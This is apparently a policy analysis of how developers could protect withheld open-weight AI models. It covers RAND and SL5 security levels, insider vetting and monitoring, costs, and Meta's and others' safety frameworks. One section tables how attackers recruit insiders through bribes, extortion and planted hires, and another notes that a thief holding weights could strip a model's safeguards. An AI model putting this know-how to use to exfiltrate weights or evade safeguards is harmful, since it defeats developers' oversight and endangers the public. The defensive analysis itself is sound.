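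A developer that deletes its weights still has the knowledge it used to train them. In RAND's July 2026 report on research know-how, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define "algorithmic insights" as techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. A developer can gather weights on a few guarded servers, but insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. They can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen, so output limits and locked server rooms do little to contain them.

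The report describes 44 ways for insights to leak. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated risks from people and poor internal processes as highly feasible for all five classes of attacker. For example, an employee might accidentally reveal a method in a conference talk. The main defence is compartmentalisation, dividing up the information so that few people know the whole method.

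The report sets five security levels for insights, parallel to those for weights. The lowest two match common industry practice. The third adds formal data classification, an insider-threat programme and network separation. The upper levels may involve shielded rooms and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Protecting insights also requires suitable security for the weights, because someone who obtains the weights can learn some of the methods behind them.

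A company can choose different security levels for its weights and its insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights, if the company thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. A similar split makes sense for a developer that fears misuse by criminals, who could run a stolen model but seldom afford to train one. The split is harder to justify when the feared thief is a state with its own data centres, because the state could use a stolen method to build the model itself.

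Many open-weight developers publish their methods along with their models, and no security level can protect a method once it is public. A developer can still withhold whatever produced the dangerous ability, such as a special set of training tasks, and it should check papers and talks for such details before publishing or presenting them.

Rebuilding a withheld model also takes less computing power as time passes. Better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. If that rate continued, after two years a rival could match a withheld model with an eighth of the original computing power, without stealing anything. A leaked method could let a rival match it sooner, even if the developer had deleted every copy of the weights.

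## Who would have to be vetted and watched?

A thief who cannot break through a withheld model's technical defences can recruit someone who already has access. To prevent this, a developer at SL3 checks every employee's background and repeatedly screens those who can reach the weights or other sensitive systems. At SL4 it also vets its investors, and at SL5 it gives key staff personal protection.

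An open-weight developer has an extra security weakness because some of its employees probably joined out of a belief in publishing models and may resent the decision to withhold one.

### How attackers recruit insiders

RAND lists five attack vectors that work by influencing people. The table gives its experts' scores, from 1 (least feasible) to 5 (most feasible).

| Method | What the attacker does | OC1 and OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
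|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribes and cooperation | Pays or persuades an employee | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Extortion | Threatens an employee, or the employee's family or friends | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Planted candidate | Trains someone to get hired | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Leverage over the company | Uses an investment, a grant or a legal threat to gain access | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Access approved by management | Persuades or pays executives to hand over access | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

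Criminal gangs can bribe and threaten people about as well as an ordinary state operation. Planting a job candidate takes more time and money, so it becomes a realistic threat only at OC4. A state can use the same trained candidate against many companies, because companies tend to hire by similar criteria.

RAND warns that recruiters can hide whom they work for and what they want, and invent an identity and a goal that suit the employee's beliefs, such as that the company should be more transparent. At a company that has just withheld a model, a recruiter could pose as an activist who wants to release it to the public. An employee who would never help a foreign intelligence service might give the weights to that activist. RAND cites Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba inside US intelligence for well over a decade. Cuba recruited her through her opposition to US policy in Central America.

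Background checks are unlikely to catch this motive, since a belief in open models is neither criminal nor unusual at such a company. The developer may do more good by explaining to its staff why it withheld the model and letting them openly debate the decision.

Some people who recruit insiders first persuade an employee to copy a file that seems unimportant, then threaten to report the employee unless the help continues. The employee can escape only by admitting the mistake, so the company has to make admitting it safe. RAND's advice on this is inconsistent. At SL2, RAND wants reporting a lost device to be "very easy and blameless", but at SL3 it suggests warning staff that the company will prosecute even negligent tampering with sensitive files. A developer would do better to threaten prosecution only for deliberate theft.

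### How many people may have access?

At SL3, RAND limits three kinds of access to people with a concrete need, and caps their number:

- 100 people may run their own code on the weights, on a server that limits output
- 50 people may work with the weights directly, on an isolated network
- 20 people may make copies of the weights

If the groups do not overlap, the caps allow a total of 170 people. That is less than 6% of the staff at a company with 3,000 employees, but 85% at one with 200. The smaller company should set lower caps, because these would exclude only 30 of its employees.

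The cap of 100 users also conflicts with the 50 monthly output quotas that RAND suggests in the same benchmark. With the same quota each, 100 accounts could copy a model out in half the time 50 would need, so a developer that wants 100 users should halve each person's quota.

A simple calculation, which is not RAND's, shows what is at stake in the dispute among RAND's experts over cutting access to the low tens. Suppose each authorised person has a 0.5% chance per year of agreeing to steal the weights, independently of the others. This figure is invented. The chance that at least one of n people agrees is then

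1 − 0.995ⁿ.

| People with access | Chance that at least one agrees in a year | Chance that at least two agree |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 0.4% |
| 50 | 22% | 2.6% |
| 100 | 39% | 9% |

Cutting access from 100 people to 20 lowers an attacker's chance of finding a willing thief from 39% to 10%. Requiring two people for every sensitive action lowers it to 9% even if all 100 keep their access, because the attacker then needs two recruits. Such a large cut in access therefore matters most where one person can still act alone. But the 9% figure is too low, because the first recruit can help find the second or trick an honest colleague into approving the theft.

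### What screening and monitoring involve

Under SL3, everyone who can access the weights or "any sensitive systems" goes through extensive screening every six months. For 170 people that means 340 screenings a year, and the true number would be higher because the code that protects the weights is also sensitive. RAND leaves the details of the screening to the developer and to US government guides on insider threats.

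At SL3, staff also learn to recognise and report suspicious behaviour, and they know that the company monitors work with the weights. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking data out of their organisations. In almost 40% of the cases, other people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. That supports training staff to report, but most cases had no such warning on record. The study covers only thieves who were caught and convicted, so it is weak evidence about more careful ones.

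At SL4, everyone with access to internal systems comes under rules like those for US agencies that handle classified data. People with direct access to the weights come under something like the Personnel Reliability Program, which the US military uses to decide who may work with nuclear weapons. RAND expects this to include some monitoring of employees and, if possible, help from counterintelligence agencies. RAND also recommends occasional integrity tests. It is unclear how well these tests predict misconduct, but at least some kinds deter it.

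SL4 also covers people who never see the weights, such as investors. An investor could push the company into a partnership that gives another institution legitimate access, and the company might not realise that an attacker had arranged it. Open-weight developers work with many outside partners, so such a proposal might look routine. RAND recommends vetting investors thoroughly and points to US defence guidelines on foreign ownership and influence. The developer should vet investors before accepting their money, because removing a shareholder is much harder than turning down an investor.

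SL5 bars anyone from working on the system alone. It also gives senior officials and people who handle sensitive material physical protection and counterintelligence support, which makes them harder to threaten. Nevo suggests that anyone who could undermine security single-handedly may need special protection. It would be safer still if nobody had that power.

None of this reliably exposes a planted employee. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider such people hard to detect and recommend limiting what any one person can access. For research know-how, they also propose mandatory holidays and job rotation at level 4, because irregularities may surface when someone else takes over the work. A developer could apply both measures to the people who manage its encryption keys. The most intrusive proposals, such as restricting researchers' travel and building living quarters on site, make less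 sense for weights, because nobody can memorize them.

### The SL5 draft's five tiers of staff

The SL5 Task Force's draft standard sorts every job into one of five "sensitivity levels", from ordinary company access (SenL-1) to custody of the weights (SenL-5). Thiergart and colleagues describe the scheme as the closest a private company can feasibly get to a government security clearance.

| Tier | Vetting | Obligations |
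|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Detailed background form | Confidentiality agreement, acknowledgement of monitoring |
| SenL-3 | The same form | Also reports foreign contacts and accepts limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Also interviews with the employee and referees | Also accepts two-person authorisation and gives notice of travel |
| SenL-5 | The same form and interviews | Also follows special rules for custodians and accepts restrictions after leaving |

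The company rescreens people every 18 months at the lowest tier and every 13 months at the highest. Both intervals are longer than the six months in RAND's SL3 benchmark, although the draft also calls for a new check whenever monitoring turns up a concern. To meet both standards, a developer would have to rescreen people every six months.

The background form is a "Private SF-86", modelled on the SF-86 that the US government uses for security clearances. A company can check the answers only against sources legally open to private employers. Thiergart and colleagues therefore leave open whether private vetting can be enough for SL5, or whether companies need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new laws.

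A developer's own vetting probably cannot suffice for SL5. A state that has spent years preparing a candidate can supply a clean record and convincing referees, and RAND's experts gave such an operation at OC5 more than an 80% chance of success against a company with basic protection. The case for government help is weaker at SL3, because RAND scores planted candidates only 1 for the attackers that SL3 is meant to stop.

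Vetting also creates files that an attacker would want. RAND lists a breach in which hackers based in China broke into the US government's personnel agency, affecting tens of millions of SF-86 security clearance records. A developer that collects similar forms will hold details of its employees' finances and foreign ties, which could help an attacker choose whom to bribe or threaten. The developer should guard those files almost as carefully as the weights.

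### How large a security team?

RAND's SL3 benchmark calls for a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of all staff, whichever is larger. SL4 calls for about 100 people or more. The table applies these rules to two invented companies.

| | Developer with 200 staff | Developer with 3,000 staff |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 team | 24 (12% of staff) | 150 (5%) |
| SL4 team | About 100 (50%) | At least 150 (5%) |
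| Members with experience of state-level attackers | At least 1 at SL3, 10 at SL4 | At least 1 at SL3, 10 at SL4 |

The larger company needs at least 150 people at SL4, not 100, because the SL3 rule still applies. For this company, moving from SL3 to SL4 mainly requires more expertise. The ten specialists need hands-on experience in both attack and defence, and the team also needs people who can find important unknown software flaws.

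At the smaller company, half the staff would have to work on security to meet SL4, not counting the guards RAND calls for. The company could hire outside specialists for some of this work, but SL4 bars third parties from the weights and the systems that hold them. A company this size that needs SL4 would probably have to grow considerably or entrust the model's weights to a larger organisation.

Neither company could assemble and vet such a team in the two weeks that Z.ai withheld GLM-5.3. A developer that might withhold a model should at least finish background checks on the training team before training ends. By the time it decides whether to withhold the model, the team may already have had access to it for months.

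### Foreign staff and employment law

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that about 70% of leading US-based AI researchers in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. A developer that excluded foreigners would lose much of its talent, and US law generally forbids employers from discriminating by national origin.

Nationality is also a poor measure of risk. US arms-export rules instead direct some employers to look for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel there, continuing contact with those countries' agents, or business ties. Having family abroad may make an employee easier to threaten, but it isn't evidence of disloyalty. Giving employees a safe way to report threats would protect both them and the weights.

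Export law can block even a trustworthy employee's access to a model. Showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to two of its models. Just Security reports that Anthropic suspended access worldwide and shut out its own foreign employees until the department lifted the order on 30 June. Any American developer that withholds a model should make sure its security team could keep working if some members suddenly lost access.

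In California, an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone must disclose the scope of the inquiry, get written permission, and let the person request a copy of the report. A counterintelligence specialist told the US Senate that these requirements can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a candidate should not see such an assessment. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive details and send the company only a recommendation, or that Congress could override the state rules for a few sensitive jobs. Nevo also raises the possibility of exemptions from employment law, citing the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent.

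But the right to see the report also protects people from mistakes. Someone who loses a job because of a secret recommendation cannot point out that the investigators confused them with another person of the same name. If lawmakers remove that right for some jobs, they should provide another way to appeal, such as an independent reviewer who can see the evidence.

Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how much monitoring is feasible under the privacy laws of California and Illinois, or how to screen non-US citizens and staff in foreign offices to an equivalent standard. Developers outside the United States have to follow their own countries' laws.

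### Remote staff, academics and false suspicion

Staff can use the isolated room only in person, so a developer with employees in several countries may have to decide who gets direct access partly by where they live.

The levels are harder to apply to academic collaborators, for whom RAND gives no separate rules. At SL3, a developer could treat a visiting researcher as an employee, screening them the same way and counting them toward the same caps. At SL4, outsiders may not access the weights, so a university team could only send staff questions to answer or experiments to run. This would be a large change for a developer used to letting any researcher download its models.

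Monitoring more employees also puts more honest ones under suspicion. As a hypothetical example, suppose a company of 3,000 has one thief, who is among the 170 people with access. Its monitoring system flags 90% of thieves and 2% of honest employees each year. If the company monitors everyone, it flags about 60 honest people, and a flagged employee has only a 1.5% chance of being the thief. If it monitors only the 170, it flags three or four honest people, and that chance rises to about 21%.

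That is a strong reason to concentrate monitoring on people with access. Even then, about four out of five flagged employees would be innocent, so an alert should lead to a discreet review and perhaps a temporary loss of access, not dismissal. Staff also need a protected way to raise concerns about the model, or monitoring may silence people who have noticed a real danger. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower protection from level 2 upwards.

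### When the government is the threat

A presidential memorandum of June 2026 offers American AI companies help vetting personnel, according to Just Security. Such help could fill gaps in private checks. US government vetting determines whether someone is fit for employment, a position of public trust or a security clearance, according to another RAND publication. Those decisions concern whether the government can trust a person, not whether that person would keep a model from the government.

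The difference matters most where intelligence services use state power against companies at home. RAND cautions that its analysis understates the difficulty in that case. A state can jail employees or their relatives and order executives to grant access. If it also runs the vetting, it knows which people can reach the weights and what might be used to pressure them.

Screening employees for loyalty does little against a state that can legally compel them to cooperate. Splitting control among people in several countries would make such pressure harder to apply, although it would also expose the developer to more governments.

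## What would it cost?

RAND gives budgets for attacks but not for defences, and it doesn't estimate the total cost of any security level. In the SL4 benchmark, the closest it comes to an estimate, RAND expects a developer to spend "a nonnegligible portion of its annual budget" on information security.

SL3 would cost an estimated $7–15 million a year for a developer with 200 employees and $40–94 million for one with 3,000. SL4 would cost the smaller developer $34–66 million a year and the larger one $57–119 million. These rough estimates combine published prices for meeting government standards with assumed prices for nearly everything else, so they show only the approximate scale of the cost. Most of the cost is salaries.

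### Published estimates for SL5

The only published cost estimate for a whole level is for SL5. In an essay for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, Nevo proposes a national sprint to SL5 that would end with full-scale secure data centres. He expects these to need "tens of billions in funding". The government would own them and run them with private partners, much as it runs the Energy Department's national laboratories. Nevo doesn't break the estimate down, and it covers facilities far larger than one withheld model needs.

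His proposal starts with small pilot sites that can run finished models but not train new ones. These may already be feasible. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes an SL5 facility of this kind and concludes that developers can build one today with proven technology, whereas RAND had judged SL5 impossible in 2024. The facility would need fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access. RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so a reliable price probably won't be available soon.

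### What the government standards cost

RAND's benchmarks include measures from three American standards. SL3 includes NIST SP 800-171, the rules for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government data, and Level 3 of CMMC, the Defense Department's scheme for checking its contractors' security. SL4 adds FedRAMP High, the strictest grade for cloud services that handle unclassified government data. RAND doesn't ask for certification, so a developer could avoid paying an assessor's fee but would still have to implement the measures.

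The Defense Department estimated that the engineering for CMMC Level 3 would cost a small organisation $2.7 million upfront and $490,000 in recurring costs, DefenseScoop reported. A Level 2 certification assessment would add nearly $105,000 for a small company and about $118,000 for a larger one, according to Jivoo. These figures come from the proposed rule. The final version, the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), followed in October 2024.

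The $2.7 million figure is too low for most AI developers. It covers only the requirements that were new for defence contractors, who were already supposed to meet NIST SP 800-171. A developer that has never worked for the government would have to pay for the NIST measures too.

FedRAMP costs vary much more. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found estimates from tens of thousands to millions of dollars, partly because agencies and cloud providers calculated their costs differently. Security Boulevard's *GAO Report Details FedRAMP ATO Challenges and Costs* (2024) reports that 13 providers spent a total of $12.4 million on initial accreditation. The average was about $950,000 per provider, ranging from $300,000 to $3.7 million.

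FedScoop's *Inside what cloud service providers spend to get FedRAMP authorized* gives an older comparison of four providers, with a median cost of $2.25 million and a range from just under $500,000 to just over $4 million. All four owned their infrastructure, as a developer at SL4 probably would, so these figures may be the better guide despite their age. Secureframe, which sells compliance software, suggests $75,000–200,000 a year for upkeep at FedRAMP Moderate and expects High to cost more.

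### An estimate for two developers

Suppose each developer withholds one model, keeps it at a single site and uses it only for research and internal work. The estimate uses RAND's minimum sizes for the security team and the following prices, all of which are assumptions except where a source is named:

- A security employee costs $200,000–400,000 a year at SL3, including benefits and equipment. At SL4 the range is $300,000–500,000, because the team needs people who can find important unknown software flaws.
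- A guard costs $80,000–120,000 a year, and it takes about five guards to staff one post day and night. SL3 gets one post and SL4 three.
- An AI chip costs $2–6 an hour. The smaller developer sets aside 64 chips for the withheld model and the larger one 512.
- Outside attack testing costs $300,000 to $1 million a year at SL3 and $1–10 million at SL4. The upper figures match RAND's budgets for the attackers that each level should stop.
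- Secure rooms and their equipment cost $500,000 to $4 million at SL3 and $3–25 million at SL4, depending on the size of the company.
- CMMC Level 3 costs the smaller developer what the Defense Department estimated, and the larger one up to ten times as much. FedRAMP High costs $500,000 to $4 million, based on FedScoop's range, plus $100,000–500,000 a year.

| Millions of dollars | 200 staff, SL3 | 200 staff, SL4 | 3,000 staff, SL3 | 3,000 staff, SL4 |
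|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure rooms and equipment | 0.5–2 | 3–15 | 1–4 | 5–25 |
| NIST SP 800-171 measures | 0.2–1 | 0.2–1 | 1–5 | 1–5 |
| CMMC Level 3 measures | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7–27 | 2.7–27 |
| FedRAMP High measures | None | 0.5–4 | None | 0.5–4 |
| **Total one-off cost** | **3–6** | **6–23** | **5–36** | **9–61** |
| Security staff | 4.8–9.6 | 30–50 | 30–60 | 45–75 |
| Guards | 0.4–0.6 | 1.2–1.8 | 0.4–0.6 | 1.2–1.8 |
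| Dedicated computing | 1.1–3.4 | 1.1–3.4 | 9–27 | 9–27 |
| Outside attack testing | 0.3–1 | 1–10 | 0.3–1 | 1–10 |
| Upkeep of the standards | 0.5 | 0.6–1 | 0.5–5 | 0.6–5.5 |
| **Total cost per year** | **7–15** | **34–66** | **40–94** | **57–119** |

Security staff account for about 60% to 90% of the yearly cost in every column, so a wrong estimate of their pay would change the total much more than a wrong estimate of the price of a secure room. If security staff cost half as much, as they might in a country with lower wages, the smaller developer's yearly bill at SL3 would fall by about a third.

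These totals include money a developer may already be spending on security. A company with 3,000 employees surely has a security team. If it already employs 100 suitable people, it needs only 50 more for SL3, and its extra yearly cost falls to roughly $20–54 million.

Moving from SL3 to SL4 would cost the smaller company more than the larger one, which already has 150 security staff at SL3. The extra cost in the first year would be $30–68 million for the smaller company and $21–51 million for the larger. SL4 would cost the smaller company $170,000–330,000 per employee each year, which few companies of that size could afford.

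The testing budget is probably the least adequate item at SL4. Even $10 million won't buy testers the tools and access that a state has built up over years.

### What slower research costs

The table leaves out the time researchers lose. RAND gives no measurements of this loss, and its experts' estimates varied widely, so the evidence is mostly opinion.

For example, if 50 researchers cost $500,000 each per year and the restrictions waste a fifth of their time, the developer loses $5 million a year. That is about as much as the low estimate for the smaller company's whole security team at SL3.

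How much time developers lose depends on how they organise the work. SL4 imposes a 24-hour wait on changes to code that handles the weights. A project that needs ten such changes, each building on the last, loses ten days, or one day if the team can submit them all together. Changes to research code that never touches the weights don't need to wait.

The SL5 Task Force's draft, by Thiergart and colleagues, uses the same separation to limit how much security slows research. It would let AI models run experiments on the isolated network, outside the enclaves that hold the weights, without full human review of the code. The experiments would run in confined environments with limited privileges. The draft would still slow work by requiring all outside data, including training data, to stay in a separate staging area until it passes screening.

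Confidential computing also costs money because encryption can slow the chips. Each 1% of speed lost on the larger developer's 512 chips would cost about $90,000–270,000 a year. Even a 10% loss, the ceiling that Gekker and colleagues set for their planned secure weight module, would cost under $3 million a year, a minor concern for a model kept for internal use. The same loss on a public service with 50,000 chips would cost roughly $90–260 million a year, which could be a major concern for a model sold to millions of people.

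The largest loss may come from limiting who can access the model, though nobody has estimated the monetary value of that loss. Someone without access might have noticed a flaw in the model or found a better use for it. An open-weight developer loses more than a closed one because it also gives up the free work that outside researchers would have done on the model.

### Which measures take weeks and which take years?

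A developer could probably issue physical login keys, require two approvals for sensitive code and block the model from its publishing tools within weeks. Hiring two dozen security staff, preparing a secure room and commissioning a serious attack test would more likely take months. These timings are estimates, because RAND gives no schedule. It does warn that some of the work for the higher levels may take years.

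The requirements that take longest to meet are at SL5. Thiergart and colleagues single out constructing buildings, procuring hardware and developing the organisation's own capabilities. A lab that asks for new security features after the chips are on sale has to wait for a later generation of chips.

RAND generally advises developers to get one security level working well before paying for the next. But a developer that has to move up several levels within a few years should start the measures that take a long time when it starts the basic ones.

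The Task Force's aim of switching to SL5 within six months applies only once a lab has the building, chips and vetted staff in place. The lab would then move its work onto the isolated network. Even six months is a long time for an open-weight developer that discovers a danger after training. It could keep the weights encrypted and offline until the secure site is ready, but nobody could use or study the model in the meantime.

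According to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), it is also simpler and more cost-effective to build protections into a data centre from the outset than to retrofit them once it is finished, and some protections can only be added at the outset.

Delay can cost more than the protections. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that opening an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre a year late would cost more than $500 million over its life, or more than 5% of its total value. If the loss is proportional to the length of the delay, holding up the whole site for two months of security work would cost over $80 million, more than the smaller developer would spend on SL4 in a year.

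A withheld model needs only part of the site. If each of the smaller developer's 64 chips draws about 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling, together they use about 0.13 megawatts. At Carnegie's rate, delaying that much capacity for a year would cost around $640,000. A developer that can separate a small secure room from the rest of the building should do so and open the rest on time.

### How the bill compares with the cost of training

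Meta's Muse Spark Open, published in October 2026, is among the largest recent open-weight models and makes a useful comparison. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per active parameter for each token of training text. The model uses 42 billion parameters per token. If Meta trained it on 30 trillion tokens (an assumption), the final run took

6 × 42 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 7.6 × 10²⁴ calculations.

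A chip that completes 400 trillion useful calculations per second would take about 5.25 million hours to do this. At the same $2–6 an hour, the run would cost roughly $10–32 million. That estimate leaves out salaries, data, failed experiments and later refinement, which can cost far more than the final run.

For the smaller developer, a year at SL3 would cost about half to two-thirds as much as such a run, and a year at SL4 would cost two to three times as much. A company that can just afford to train a model of this kind might therefore be unable to afford to protect it from a state.

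Security would add proportionally less to the cost of a frontier model, whose weights, according to IAPS, represent hundreds of millions of dollars of computing, data and labour. If a model cost $300 million to develop, a year of SL4 at the larger company would add 19–40% to that cost. That is still a lot of money, but it is easier for a company to justify as protection for its investment.

### Can one withheld model justify the cost?

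The cost is easier to judge per month of secrecy gained. Under the illustrative theft rates used earlier, a developer with a one-year lead gains four months of secrecy by moving from SL2 to SL3. The smaller developer would pay about $10–21 million in the first year, or $3–5 million for each month gained. With a three-month lead, it gains only two weeks. Even if it could hire the security team for just those three months, it would pay $10–19 million per month of secrecy gained.

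The step to SL4 is much harder to justify if the worry is public misuse, because it would gain the smaller developer less than a month, at a rate of $33–76 million per month. If the worry is a hostile state, it would gain about four months, at $7–17 million per month. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the state could do with the model, which may be enormous but is hard to estimate.

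In his essay for IFP, Nevo argues that companies bear only a fraction of the damage from a stolen model, and that a company that invests heavily in security when its competitors don't puts itself at a disadvantage. The incentive to invest is even weaker for a shelved model, which earns no revenue to pay for its protection. A developer could therefore rationally decide that SL3 is too expensive even when society would gain from it.

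Protecting a second withheld model costs far less than protecting the first. The same staff, guards and rooms can protect both, so the smaller developer's main added cost would be $1–3 million a year for computing. A company that expects to withhold a series of models, as Meta's stated policy implies, has a much stronger case for building a permanent secure site than one that withholds a single model as an exception.

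Developers may also have cheaper improvements to make first. Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society to rank security projects by importance and by cost-effectiveness. Confidential computing came fourth for importance and the secure weight module eighth, but neither was among the six most cost-effective projects. Those six included a shared library of security guidance, specifications for top-tier attack testing and incident response plans. Some of the paper's contributors work for Irregular, a company that sells attack testing, and the paper acknowledges that its recommendations could expand the market for that work.

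### Deleting the model or renting secure hosting

Deleting the model costs almost nothing at first, but the developer may later want it back and have to retrain it. If there is a 25% chance of that and retraining costs $10–32 million, the expected cost is about $3–8 million. The smaller developer would spend more than that on its first year at SL3. Deletion is therefore cheaper if the developer has no clear plan to use or publish the model, unless the model contains the results of expensive experiments that the developer couldn't easily repeat.

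Encrypted offline storage costs more than deletion, but it saves the cost of dedicated chips.

Renting secure hosting would let developers share their largest cost, staff. If five small developers shared a 100-person SL4 team equally, each would pay $6–10 million a year for it instead of $30–50 million. Each would still need some security staff of its own, because a secure host can't vet a developer's researchers or find the copies they made during training.

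Ordinary cloud hosting doesn't meet SL4, though RAND thinks a more specialised service might. Nevo's proposed pilot sites would suit a developer withholding a model better, since he suggests using them as emergency facilities for models found to be dangerous only after training. But the American government would own the sites, so they would be a poor option for a Chinese developer or anyone who wants to keep a model from every government.

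A shared site would hold several dangerous models at once, so it would attract stronger attackers than any one of its customers would alone. It would also break RAND's ban on third-party access unless the hardware could hide the weights from the host, which current chips can't reliably do. A small developer that fears criminals may still be safer with a well-run host than with its own inexperienced team. But if the developer fears a state, it would have to trust the host's guards and technicians as much as its own staff.

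## What have open-weight developers promised, and what does the law require?

Among the main developers that publish some of their models' weights, only Google names a RAND level for protecting the models it withholds. Meta, OpenAI and NVIDIA promise to protect unreleased weights but don't name a level. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not known to have made a comparable promise.

California requires the largest developers to publish and follow rules for securing unreleased weights, but each company writes its own. The European Union requires adequate security for the most capable models, but this probably doesn't cover a model that a developer shelves before offering it in Europe. The US government's testing scheme is voluntary.

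### How Meta's rules changed

Meta (2025) set its first rules for dangerous models in its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025. The rules depend on how much a model would help with a "threat scenario", a route to catastrophe such as a small group making a chemical weapon. Meta replaced the framework with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* in April 2026.

| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
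| **High risk:** when it applies | The model significantly helps with a threat scenario but doesn't make it possible | Deploying the model could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario |
| Who may access the weights | A core research team | "Heightened access controls" |
| Security | Protections against hacking or exfiltration | Protections against tampering or exfiltration |
| What happens to the model | No release; Meta works to reduce the risk to moderate | Deployment only once the risk is moderate or lower |
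| **Critical risk:** when it applies | The model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, and Meta can't reduce the risk | The same, or further development alone could substantially contribute to one |
| Who may access the weights | A small number of experts | "Heightened access controls", overseen by one or both of two named executives |
| Security | Protections as far as feasible and practicable | The same |
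| What happens to the model | Development stops | Development continues only if the risks are acceptable |

In both versions, Meta promises to protect a critical-risk model only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". Its promise for high-risk models has no such limit, so the wording is weakest for the models that would do the most harm if stolen.

Part of that limit is reasonable, because states are more likely to want a critical-risk model and no developer can guarantee that it would stop them. RAND is equally cautious about SL5. But "commercially practicable" lets Meta decide that a feasible protection costs too much, and Meta doesn't say how it would decide. The promise would be much stronger if Meta named a minimum security level that applied whatever the cost.

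Meta's announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), calls the new version "more rigorous", and in some ways it is. A model can now count as critical without being the essential factor in a threat scenario, and Meta also considers the loss of human control over AI. It names the executives responsible and promises regular public reports.

The rules on access to the weights, however, became vaguer. An outsider could ask Meta who belonged to the "core research team" and whether anyone else had access, but "heightened" only means stricter than before. Meta's change log records the change from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", but not the removal of the limits on who may have access.

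The 2025 rules already required Meta to reduce a high-risk model's risk to moderate, at which point Meta could release it, so the change in the release rule matters less than it seems.

Meta also argues that strictly limiting access to the weights is incompatible with active development, because more of the team has to work with the model. RAND's restricted interfaces are meant to ease this conflict, but Meta doesn't discuss them.

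Meta does give numbers elsewhere in the same document. As an example, it would require a model to respond safely to at least 80% of a set of questions related to biological weapons, and to 40% when testers use standard tricks to get around its safeguards. But it gives no figure for weight security, such as a limit on how many people may have access or how much data may leave the system.

### Would Meta's rules cover a shelved model?

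Meta assigns a risk rating by testing a version of the model without safeguards, then has to put the matching security in place before it can consider deployment. As a precaution, it treats a model as high risk for hacking if the model solves at least 75% of the simple challenges in any category, with ten tries at each. That rating holds until Meta has finished harder tests, so the model should get extra protection while its real danger is still uncertain.

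Before that, security is looser. For moderate-risk models, Meta's security measures "depend on the deployment strategy". If Meta plans to publish a model, it has little reason to guard the weights closely, and researchers could make many copies of them before a test reveals that the model is dangerous.

The rules cover a shelved Meta model less clearly than one Meta sells as a service. Meta defines "Frontier AI" as models it is developing for deployment, and counts use by its own staff as deployment. It promises a basic level of weight security for models that it releases. It also says that a model needs protection throughout its life if it reaches a danger threshold, so a model rated high-risk and then shelved is probably covered. A model shelved before Meta rates it might not be covered.

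Outsiders would learn little about a withheld model in either case. Meta publishes a "preparedness report" that includes an overview of its weight security when it releases a model. For models it uses only internally, it promises to give the relevant authorities a summary "as appropriate".

The April 2026 framework may already be out of date. When Meta published Muse Spark Open in October, it said it had tested the model under a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework".

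### Muse Spark as a test of the rules

Meta had to apply the April rules almost immediately. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, the first Muse Spark probably reached the high-risk threshold for chemical and biological weapons without safeguards. After adding them, Meta rated the remaining risk moderate or lower and released the model in its own assistant, without publishing the weights.

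That second rating depends on the weights staying secure. Meta did not test what someone could do by training the model for malicious purposes, because it assumed that users would not have the weights. A thief would have them, and could bypass the model's safeguards and the monitoring in Meta's assistant. If someone stole the weights, the high-risk rating would better reflect the danger.

Meta lists five security practices:

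- a central inventory of model weights, with a process for finding unregistered copies
- a sensitivity score for each saved version, with stricter controls for higher scores
- limits on who can read or change the weights
- continuous monitoring for theft and tampering
- research into likely attackers

The inventory is especially relevant to a developer that decides late to withhold a model, since it could help find copies made during training. But Meta doesn't name a security level or say which attackers these practices should stop. The list also doesn't include a cap on the number of people with access or a limit on outgoing data. A company at either SL2 or SL4 could truthfully publish the same list.

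Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* also has a section on weight security, so Meta seems to be including these descriptions in its reports regularly. They would be more useful if each stated the security goal and whether outside testers had confirmed that Meta met it.

### Promises from other developers

Twenty companies have promised to publish a safety framework by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which began at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. METR counted twelve that had published one by December 2025. Mistral, a French open-weight developer, and Z.ai signed but were not among the twelve. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign.

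OpenAI, which publishes a few open models alongside its closed ones, has the clearest rule about when protections must start. If a model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, OpenAI promises "appropriate security controls" during development. If the model creates a new kind of severe threat, safeguards apply during development whether or not OpenAI plans to deploy it, so shelving the model would not cancel the promise. But the word "appropriate" lets OpenAI choose how strong the controls are.

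NVIDIA publishes its Nemotron models, but under its framework it will at first restrict access to the weights of a frontier-level model to essential staff. METR does not list NVIDIA among the companies that set capability thresholds. NVIDIA instead judges a model's risk by its capabilities, intended use and degree of autonomy, which makes it harder to predict when the restriction would apply or end.

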